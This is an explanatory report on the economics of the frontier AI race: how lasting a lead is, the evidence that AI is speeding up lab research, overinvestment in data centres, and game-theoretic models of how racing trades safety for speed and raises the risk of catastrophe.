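| 12 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 3 months |

The follower always reaches a level three months after the leader did, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in three months. A lucky breakthrough therefore does less to help the follower catch up. A four-level breakthrough would have put the follower in front at the start, but would leave it two levels behind a few months later.

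The gap grows in months as well only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to get through the same levels. That could happen if the leader's success brings in money for more computing power, or if the follower loses its best researchers. It could also happen if knowledge brings increasing returns, which in Doraszelski's model can let the leader extend its lead.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on well-defined tasks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When it included other developers'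 models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Success rates ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

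When AI completes more tasks, research may not speed up by the same amount. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes half as long as before. Commenters raised this limit in response to Thomas Kwa of METR, who had analyzed Anthropic's coding gains. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the work AI does worst.

Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has almost levelled off while agent use has soared. Grendel1209 argues that a large speed-up from AI should be visible at both OpenAI and Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. This is a reasonable challenge to METR's explanation of the speed-up, though researchers with better tools might run fewer but better experiments.

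Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical still. He estimates that AI can complete real research tasks 80 percent of the time only if they would take a person no more than about 12 minutes at OpenAI, or about 9 minutes at Google. Projecting from benchmark scores puts that limit at almost 27 hours. If Naam is right, neither company is close to automating its research or far ahead of the other.

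Google has given differing accounts of its recent AI progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it credited an unusually good result for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress.

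The two statements can both be true. AI may have taken over some of people's work without raising the overall pace, and about 88 percent of Google's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so its situation may also have changed in those weeks. The October report is stronger evidence because it includes a measurement, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about a run of successful launches.

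AI-assisted research does not seem to have produced a lasting lead yet. Suppose that Anthropic and Google were level in October 2025, and that Anthropic then advanced at 1.9 times the old pace while Google stayed at the old pace. A year later, Google would have been almost eleven months of ordinary progress behind. Instead, Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

Anthropic may have had stronger models that it had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when analysts count such models. But he reports that an estimate of the acceleration without the newest of them was still about 1.7, which would have put Google more than eight months behind. It is more likely that Google also sped up or made up the difference with computing power.

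Computing power could itself make a lead last. Todd notes that revenue pays for more computing power, which helps a company build its next model and earn more revenue. OpenAI thinks a shortage of computing power may hold back research more as AI removes other obstacles. The advantage would then go to whoever can buy the most chips, who may not be the current leader. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International.

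### What rivals can see and copy

Companies can test each other's products as soon as they come out, but they know much less about what their rivals have not released. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

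Public statements can be too vague to help a rival judge its position. Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of the report put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A rival reading only the public version could not have known whether the speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 1.97.

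In the information-lag model, secrecy about new AI models keeps followers in the race. If companies keep new models to themselves for three months, a follower three months behind has reason to continue. The leader also loses one benefit of being ahead, because a rival won't quit over a lead it can't see. The leader could publish proof, but the details that would convince a rival might also help that rival catch up.

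Copying shortens leads more directly. A published paper, a leak or a researcher who changes jobs can spare a follower from repeating the leader's failed experiments. Selling the product helps followers too, because a rival can ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. If rivals could copy every advance within three months of its release, no lead in released models could last longer than that. Copying can't put a follower in front, though, which is consistent with open-weight developers having stayed a few months behind.

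A steady gap would also appear if the followers did their own research at the leaders' pace. The explanations differ on what happens when the leading companies hold back their best models. Followers that depend on copying would have nothing new to copy and fall further behind those models, while followers that rely on their own research would keep up.

### A finish line or a series of races

In the preemption models, the race ends when someone wins a prize, but the AI race has had no such end so far. Each new AI model earns money until a better one replaces it, much as each innovation displaces the last in Reinganum's model of successive races.

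A follower has more reason to keep competing in a series of races than in a single race. Suppose that each generation of models brings the winner 100 and costs each of two companies 15 in research, and that the last winner has a 90 percent chance of winning again. The follower expects to lose 5 on the next race, so it would quit if there were no others. But winning would also make it the favourite in the race after that. If each race counts for 20 percent less than the one before, staying in the series is worth about 64 to the follower after research costs.

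In a single race, the follower would need at least a 15 percent chance of winning to justify the cost. In the series, it needs only about 4 percent. A follower could therefore lose many races in a row and still be right to continue, as long as a lead in one generation doesn't make the leader almost certain to win the next.

The series might end if AI became able to do AI research without people. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. Google DeepMind says its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence, but people disagree about what that term means, so nobody could say exactly when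 a company had achieved it.

Reaching full automation first might matter little if a rival did the same three months later, unless the leader could use those months to build a lead too large to close. In this respect, the AI race could resemble Vickers's tug-of-war, which a firm wins by getting far enough ahead. In that model, the follower's effort falls steeply as the gap widens, so the fact that AI companies a few months behind are competing hard is poor evidence that they would keep competing against a much larger lead.

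### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

The table sets the conditions behind the main results against the evidence from late 2026.

| Classical result | Condition | Does it hold in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead makes the follower quit | The leader can always stay ahead | Fails for released models; unknown for unreleased ones |
| | Rivals see each other's progress at once | Fails |
| | The prize can support one firm but not two | Probably fails so far |
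| An incumbent outbids a newcomer | Enough spending makes success certain | Fails |
| Luck keeps the follower in the race | A follower can complete an important step first | Holds among the leading companies |
| Hidden progress keeps the follower in the race | It trails by no more than one information lag | Plausible for the closest rivals; unknown for others |
| The leader works harder than the follower | Firms adjust their effort to their positions | Unknown, because research budgets are hard to compare |
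| The follower works harder and narrows the gap | Knowledge does not bring increasing returns | Unknown, and AI-assisted research could reverse it |

The most useful measurement would be the time between two companies reaching the same capability inside their laboratories. If the second company reached each of three successive levels three months after the leader, it would be keeping pace, even if the gap in capability were growing. If the delays were three, five and then nine months, it would be falling further behind.

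No outsider can make this comparison yet, because it requires internal dates and scores from at least two companies on the same tests. METR has had access to such data at Anthropic, and could look for a hardening lead if a rival gave it similar access. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI speeds up their research, but the companies' current indicators measure different things. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the share of research work that its AI leads, which was 26 percent in August, while OpenAI counts the tasks its agents complete.

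Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. When two models score close to the maximum on a test, the test can't show how much better one of them is, so a lead may appear to shrink while it is growing.

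## How much does the winner take in AI, and does the contest cause overspending?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five largest operators of data centres, are on track to spend $775 billion to $800 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is about three times what they spent in 2024, according to the company blog Lightsource, which bases the range on the companies' second-quarter disclosures. In January, analysts had expected about $485 billion. By August, Nvidia's chief financial officer was citing forecasts of $1.3 trillion for 2027.

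Whether firms in a patent race spend too much or too little depends as much on what the losers get as on what the winner gets.

### Revenue, losses and borrowed money

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Firms in any patent race pay for research before they can collect the prize, so a loss like this doesn't prove overspending.

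The data-centre companies have other businesses to draw on, but they are borrowing too. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, says in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that the companies' AI commitments are growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* cites a Bloomberg report that the five companies have doubled their debt in five years, adding about $350 billion. In January 2026, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* still judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

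Some of the AI industry's revenue reflects less outside demand than it appears to. In what the Bank for International Settlements calls circular financing, a chip maker or data-centre company buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy chips or computing power in return. If a supplier invests $10 billion and gets $10 billion of orders back, its sales rise even though no outside customer has spent anything.

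### How much is left for second place

A few companies make most of the leading AI models, and users are slow to switch. SUERF's *Unpacking the AI Supply Chain* reports that ChatGPT had 60 percent of its market in 2024 and raises the possibility of winner-take-all outcomes within narrow markets. But that share still left 40 percent to rivals, and the company with the best model has changed several times since.

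Price competition reduces what any winner can charge. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) reports that the price of AI close to the best available collapsed in 2025, and attributes this to close rivalry. Cheaper chips and more efficient models would also have lowered prices, so rivalry probably explains only part of the fall.

Copying shortens the time a leader can charge extra. Suppose the best model earns its owner an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. A one-year lead is worth $12 billion and a three-month lead $3 billion. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about three or four months on average, which suggests that the premium for being first is often brief. The premium could last much longer if a lead in AI research ever became permanent.

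Commentators disagree about whether private companies invest too much or too little in AI. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that AI models lack the network effects that gave earlier technology platforms their monopolies, so much of the benefit goes to the rest of the economy and companies invest too little. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) argues that companies invest too much, because each new model destroys the profits of an older model before society has made full use of the older one.

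Both forces can operate at once. The benefits to users are easier to measure for single tasks than for the whole economy. The BIS reports that studies of single tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50 percent, while estimates of economy-wide productivity gains are usually below 1 percent over a long horizon.

### The BIS model of the investment race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, quantifies the overspending. It models a contest in which firms compete for a few dominant positions. The model is related to patent race models, and the paper cites Loury's model and Gilbert and Newbery's auction.

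An AI firm that invests more improves its chance of a dominant position, partly at its rivals' expense. As in patent races, it ignores their loss when deciding how much to invest. Being early also helps, so firms commit money before they know how much customers will pay. They fund this by borrowing or through circular deals, in which suppliers invest in their own customers.

If revenue then falls short of expectations, indebted firms have to sell equipment. AI hardware has few other uses, so its price falls sharply when many firms sell at once. The losses grow with debt. One firm's failure can spread to firms that own stakes in it or depend on its orders, especially when a few companies dominate the network.

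Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount under a conservative baseline, and about three times that amount if demand is less elastic, meaning that a price cut raises sales by less.

The BIS also used the model to compare a scenario in which AI earns its full expected revenue with one in which its productivity is half as high and some of the financing collapses. As firms commit more capital, the sector's surplus shrinks, and it can become negative in the second scenario.

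### What drives the estimate

A simpler contest shows why the second prize and the elasticity of demand matter so much. Suppose five companies build computing capacity, divide part of the industry's revenue in proportion to their capacity, and share the rest equally. Doubling total capacity raises revenue by 41 percent when demand is more elastic, but by only 19 percent when it is less elastic, because prices then have to fall further before customers will use the new capacity.

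| Share of revenue that depends on relative capacity | Investment compared with the joint best, more elastic demand | Investment compared with the joint best, less elastic demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 times | 5.1 times |
| 75% | 2.0 times | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 1.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 0.4 times | 1.0 times |

When demand is less elastic, most of what a company earns from new capacity is taken from its rivals, so companies overinvest more. When more of the revenue is shared among companies regardless of their size, overinvestment shrinks and can turn into underinvestment. If 64 percent of revenue depended on relative capacity, companies would invest 1.5 times the amount that is best for them jointly when demand is more elastic, and 2.9 times that amount when it is less elastic. These numbers resemble the BIS results, but nobody knows the true share for AI, and a different share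 would change the conclusion.

The table uses the companies' joint profit to judge investment. The surplus in the BIS's two scenarios is a similar measure, equal to revenue minus capital spending and debt service. Neither measure includes what users gain beyond the price they pay. That gain can be large when extra capacity drives prices down, because customers save what the companies lose.

Counting the value customers get beyond what they pay can reverse the conclusion that companies overspend. If demand in the example has the same elasticity at every price, customers in the more elastic case value the service at twice what they pay, and the best investment for society is 4 times the companies' joint best. In the less elastic case, they value it at four times what they pay, and the best investment for society is 6.3 times the joint best. Every entry in the table is below the best level for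 society in its case, including the entries that looked most wasteful.

This reversal assumes that customers use all the capacity. Customers benefit much less from computing power that rivals use to train near-identical models, and a financial bust would hurt people outside the industry. The share of spending that goes into duplicated research therefore matters as much as the total. Insofar as a calculation counts only revenue, it is more useful for judging whether investors will get their money back than whether the public is getting too much AI.

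The BIS model also assumes that companies are investing to beat each other. A company with no rivals would also build data centres if it expected enough customers. Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that demand for AI is "clearly vast" and could justify a large expansion, as PYMNTS reports, and applies the warning only to the extent that the desire to beat rivals shapes today's decisions. The comparison with canals, railways and the dotcom boom is weaker evidence for the warning than it seems, because it includes only booms that ended badly and so can't show how often booms fail.

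### Speed bought with safety

A contest can waste money without doing lasting damage. The danger is greater if companies win by moving people and computing power away from safety work.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a given level of skill and chooses once how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team builds the AI, and that team's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The model is static, so no team can fall behind and respond, but teams still skimp on safety to finish first. Adding teams can increase the danger, which also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

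In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms leads them to favor speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of the firms succeeds. This resembles Lee and Wilde's result about the number of firms, but here the extra effort on speed comes at the expense of safety.

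Suppose a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance of catastrophe equals the share of the winner's resources spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, every firm loses 100, including any that quit the race.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, which is also the chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that quits while the others carry on |
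|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 6 | 29% | −18 | −29 |

With more rivals, a firm that favours safety is more likely to lose to a faster one. Its own precautions then protect it less, because whether there is a catastrophe depends on the winner's choices.

The critical market size in this example is three firms. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if there are fewer than three, but would be better off if nobody could build it if there are more. Quitting would leave a firm even worse off, because it would still face the catastrophe but have no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). It could also explain why company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions, since a rule that binds every firm removes the pressure to keep pace.

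In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses once the number of firms passes the critical size. Impatience helps to explain the reversal. In a small race, firms expect to gain from AGI, so their dislike of waiting pushes them toward speed. More resources shorten the wait, which lets them give a larger share to safety. In a crowded race, firms expect to lose from AGI, so they are less inclined to rush, and more resources weaken that restraint. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among a few firms more dangerous and a crowded race safer.

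### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the hurry comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring harm to others. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering behind AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

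Each laboratory adds to a shared hazard of disaster, both by using powerful models and by training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces the hazard from both sources. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been, so reaching those levels later can be safer.

Arriving earlier helps a laboratory win a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory with a one-year lead over two equally placed rivals would win 55 percent of the time. In Gan's main case, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

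Call V the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A laboratory slows down until V has fallen to the benefit of arriving a month sooner. That point depends on what the laboratory takes into account:

Common rule: V = r

Separate laboratories without a contest: V = Nr

Race: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, all the laboratories arrive together and count the full reduction in hazard, so discounting is their only reason to hurry. A laboratory acting separately counts only one Nth of the hazard it creates, so r becomes Nr. The last term represents the business it hopes to take from its rivals.

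If there are three laboratories, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, these thresholds are 0.25, 0.75 and about 8.3 percent a month. A racing laboratory therefore delays a month only if this removes at least 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

| What each laboratory takes into account | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
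|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and a third of the hazard it creates | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest and all of the hazard it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the hazard it creates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Cutting research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent makes the takeoff period less than four times as long, because the model assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of the total is then more computing power than 50 percent was at the start. The slow path depends on that growth continuing for nearly six years.

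A milder rule would achieve less. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best such rule would set research at 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

### Why the order of removal matters

The contest accounts for either 91 or 39 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, depending on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. If laboratories instead start by counting all of the hazard they create, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then closes the rest of the gap.

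The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. The better odds of winning are worth 2.5 percent a month to a laboratory. If the laboratory bears only a third of the hazard, delay must remove three times as much hazard, 7.5 percent a month, to outweigh that gain. Either force alone produces a much slower race than the two together. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. The average is a reasonable summary, but a policy that removes only one force will have the effect calculated for removing that force alone.

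The contest also matters less when AI is less dangerous. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is counted first, 20 percent when it is counted second, and 44 percent on average.

The prize structure has a large effect on speed in Gan's model, as it does on spending in the BIS model. The table holds κ constant and varies what losers get.

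| Loser's payoff as a share of the winner's | Research share when racing | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 50% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

If customers switched easily between similar models, and second place earned half as much as first, competition would be much slower than in Gan's main case. The evidence on prices and short leads makes that plausible for today's products. But the prize that matters here is the one companies expect at the end of a takeoff, which could be split far less evenly than today's market.

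Laboratories also devote more of their computing power to research when there are more of them, rising from 11 percent with two laboratories to 95 percent, the most that the model allows, with four. This calculation divides a fixed total hazard among the laboratories. If each new laboratory added its own hazard instead, individual laboratories could slow down as others joined, but the total risk would still rise in Gan's calculations.

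### Which inputs are assumptions

The 18-month race is an input to the model. Gan took the length of the takeoff period and the 75 percent probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. He then chose κ to make that share an equilibrium. The model therefore can't show that laboratories would race at this speed. It calculates how much a common rule would slow them down if they did.

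He also assumed the prize's share of the industry's value, the discount rate, the growth of computing power and how hazard rises with capability. The safety value of delay depends on another judgment in the AI Futures Project's example, that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure to danger, so a common rule would not slow development, and neither would racing laboratories.

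The calculation no longer works if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because no value of κ would then make laboratories choose the 50 percent share. With a shorter takeoff and κ unchanged, they would race even faster. Over a wide range of other values, removing the contest first still closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap, so the direction of the result depends less on the inputs than the figure of 69 months does.

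The common rule is a cooperative benchmark, not a social optimum. It leaves out the benefits to other people of having advanced AI sooner, which would favour a faster pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone outside the laboratories, which would favour a slower one.

### What full openness would do

Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would be rewarded for speed. Because each laboratory's research would move all of them forward together, each would have the same share in the benefits of its work as in the hazard, and would weigh the two as a single owner would.

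In practice, laboratories are less open than this. A laboratory that publishes its findings after three months keeps a three-month head start, and keeping research private gives rivals a reason to hurry again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The result depends on the assumption that research costs the laboratories nothing. In Doraszelski's race with free copying, both firms hold back because each pays for its own research. Gan's laboratories have no such reason to hold back, because their payoff ignores the revenue they could earn by using the same chips to serve customers. If the payoff included that revenue, open laboratories might move even more slowly than the common rule requires.

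### The White House accord

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

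Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. It could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would then put all their remaining computing power into research, undoing part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

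A voluntary promise to slow down would also do little unless every laboratory kept it. If one laboratory alone adopted the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

These calculations treat audits only as a way to get more or better safety research. An auditor who found a serious fault might also persuade a board to delay an AI model, which would slow the company directly. Gan's model does not include such delays, and he acknowledges that it does not measure how well the accord's monitoring and oversight would work.

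## Does the danger of a shared disaster slow the race?

In a classic patent race, the losing firm loses only what it spent. A company building advanced AI could also lose everything through a rival's mistake. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether a large enough danger would make every competitor slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, however large the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* that it can, provided that each firm soon sees when the other stops. They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a firm that holds back changes what its rival does.

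### A disaster that cancels out

Tan models two players, which he thinks of as countries, that can each launch AGI. Launching costs I. With probability π the system is safe and has a value of V, of which the player that launches first keeps all but a share S. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each player D, no matter which of them launched it. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

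Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player launches as soon as leading is worth more than following, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's timing game. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal, the disaster term, (1 − π)D, is on both sides and cancels. What remains is

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The value at which a player launches therefore doesn't depend on D at all.

Suppose launching costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The table shows how valuable the system must be to meet each of three standards.

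| Standard | Disaster costs each player 100 | Disaster costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The launch is worth the risk to the player that makes it | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The launch is worth the risk to both players together | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Between the values in the top two rows, players launch even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the disaster, because a worse disaster raises the value needed to justify a launch but not the value at which players start to race.

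If the system is worth 20 and the disaster would mean a loss of 100, a player expects to lose 14 by launching and 20 by following, so launching is the better choice. But if nobody launched, each player would get zero, which is better than either loss.

### What the comparison leaves out

Tan compares leading with following, so he assumes that if one player holds back, the other launches at once. That is reasonable if both players expect a launch to become profitable eventually, because each would then try to launch before the other. Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of going first.

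A small change to Tan's model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that a player's restraint lowers the overall probability of disaster by x, perhaps because its rival sometimes waits too and does more safety work. With a winner-take-all prize, holding back is then better than launching if

xD > πV − I

When the system is worth 20, the right-hand side is 6. If a disaster means a loss of 100, a player should hold back when doing so cuts the probability of disaster from 20 percent to less than 14 percent. If the loss is 1,000, a cut to less than 19.4 percent is enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters again as soon as restraint affects its probability at all.

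Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A country that decides not to strike first can usually expect to avoid the war, so the destruction a war would cause deters it from striking. In the AGI race he describes, a country that waits is no safer than one that launches.

The cancellation also requires both players to be equally careful. Suppose a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 80 percent but its rival's with only 75 percent. If the loss from a disaster is 100, the player will launch when its system is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. If the loss is 200, it will launch even a worthless system to keep the rival from launching first. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium, and it means that a bigger disaster speeds up the race. If the player instead thought its rival's system was safer, at 85 percent, then with a loss of 100 it would wait until the value reached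 18.75.

Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the description. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example of responsible practice, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is nevertheless racing towards superintelligence, which leads other companies to race too.

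Tan doubts that a smaller accident, or "warning shot", would persuade competitors to slow down, as many people hope. If the accident only convinced players that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, the threshold would stay the same, or fall for a player that trusted itself more than its rival. But Tan's result is about how bad a disaster would be, and an accident could also teach players that their systems are less safe. If the probability of safety fell from 80 to 50 percent, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, because the launch would be less likely to earn the prize.

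### Making the leader pay or share

Tan's two remedies treat the leader and the follower differently to give the leader a reason to wait. One makes only the leader liable for an extra payment if its system turns out to be unsafe. In his formula, this payment must equal 2D, or 200 in the example, for the leader to wait until the launch is good for both players.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and afterwards there might be no court left to collect it. He points out that a smaller liability still helps. An extra charge of 50 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 25. He also proposes that developers deposit money before they launch and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. This penalty could be much smaller than 2D because, in the example, a certain loss of 40 deters a player as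 much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. Safety would then depend heavily on how good the certifiers were.

Ordinary lawsuits can't do this, because they come after the harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think new AI laws should leave existing liability in place, but that liability alone can't ensure safety.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share must be at least

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

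which is 40 percent in the example and approaches half as the disaster gets worse. One way to arrange this is a windfall clause, a binding promise to distribute part of the profits from advanced AI. The difficulty is that the promise has to bind the winner after it has won. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else, and a rival that believes this has little reason to trust the promise.

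Tan is less confident about monitoring. A player that can verify that its rival is years from being able to launch can take its time. But if it sees that the rival is close, it may launch an unsafe system to go first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### When each firm can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* replaces the single launch with gradual progress. Two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The hazard rate of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and is above zero only while that firm is still advancing. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If both stop before a disaster, the danger ends and each keeps earning money from what it has built.

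A firm that advances for a little longer raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should continue as long as that percentage is greater than the chance of disaster. For example, advancing is worth the risk if another year of progress would add about 20 percent to the firm's future profits and carry a 10 percent chance of disaster.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a logit contest, firms divide a market according to how advanced they are. If x₁ and x₂ are the firms' years of progress, firm 1's share of the market is

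e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

Suppose γ, which measures how sensitive customers are to a lead, is 0.4 a year, so that a firm with a one-year lead wins 60 percent of the market. Suppose also that the hazard rate after t years of progress is 0.02t, or 2 percent a year after one year and 20 percent a year after ten, and that the market stays the same size however advanced the firms become.

When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of γ/2, or 20 percent a year. The hazard reaches the same rate after ten years. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go further. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will stop too, because the gain from pulling ahead no longer justifies the hazard. Either firm can end the race by stopping, and both prefer to end it.

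There is also a lower limit on where the frontier stops. A firm whose rival had made no progress would gain at a rate of 0.4/(e^(0.4t) + 1), which equals the hazard after about 3.7 years. A more advanced rival gives the firm at least as much reason to continue, so the frontier stops between about 3.7 and 10 years in every equilibrium.

The table compares one such equilibrium with two other outcomes, at an interest rate of 5 percent. It measures each firm's value in years of the whole market's profits.

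| Outcome | Firm that stops first | Other firm | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm starts | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| One stops after 6.6 years and the other after 7.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 45% |
| Both continue for ten years | 5.3 | 5.3 | 63% |

The firm that stops first ends up with only 39 percent of the market. It still does better than if both had continued for ten years, because its rival stops soon afterwards and the danger ends. Tan's model rules out this response from the rival.

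However, the firms show restraint only late. They accept a 45 percent chance of losing everything, while a common owner of both would never start the race, because it doesn't enlarge the market. Each firm would also prefer that the other stop first.

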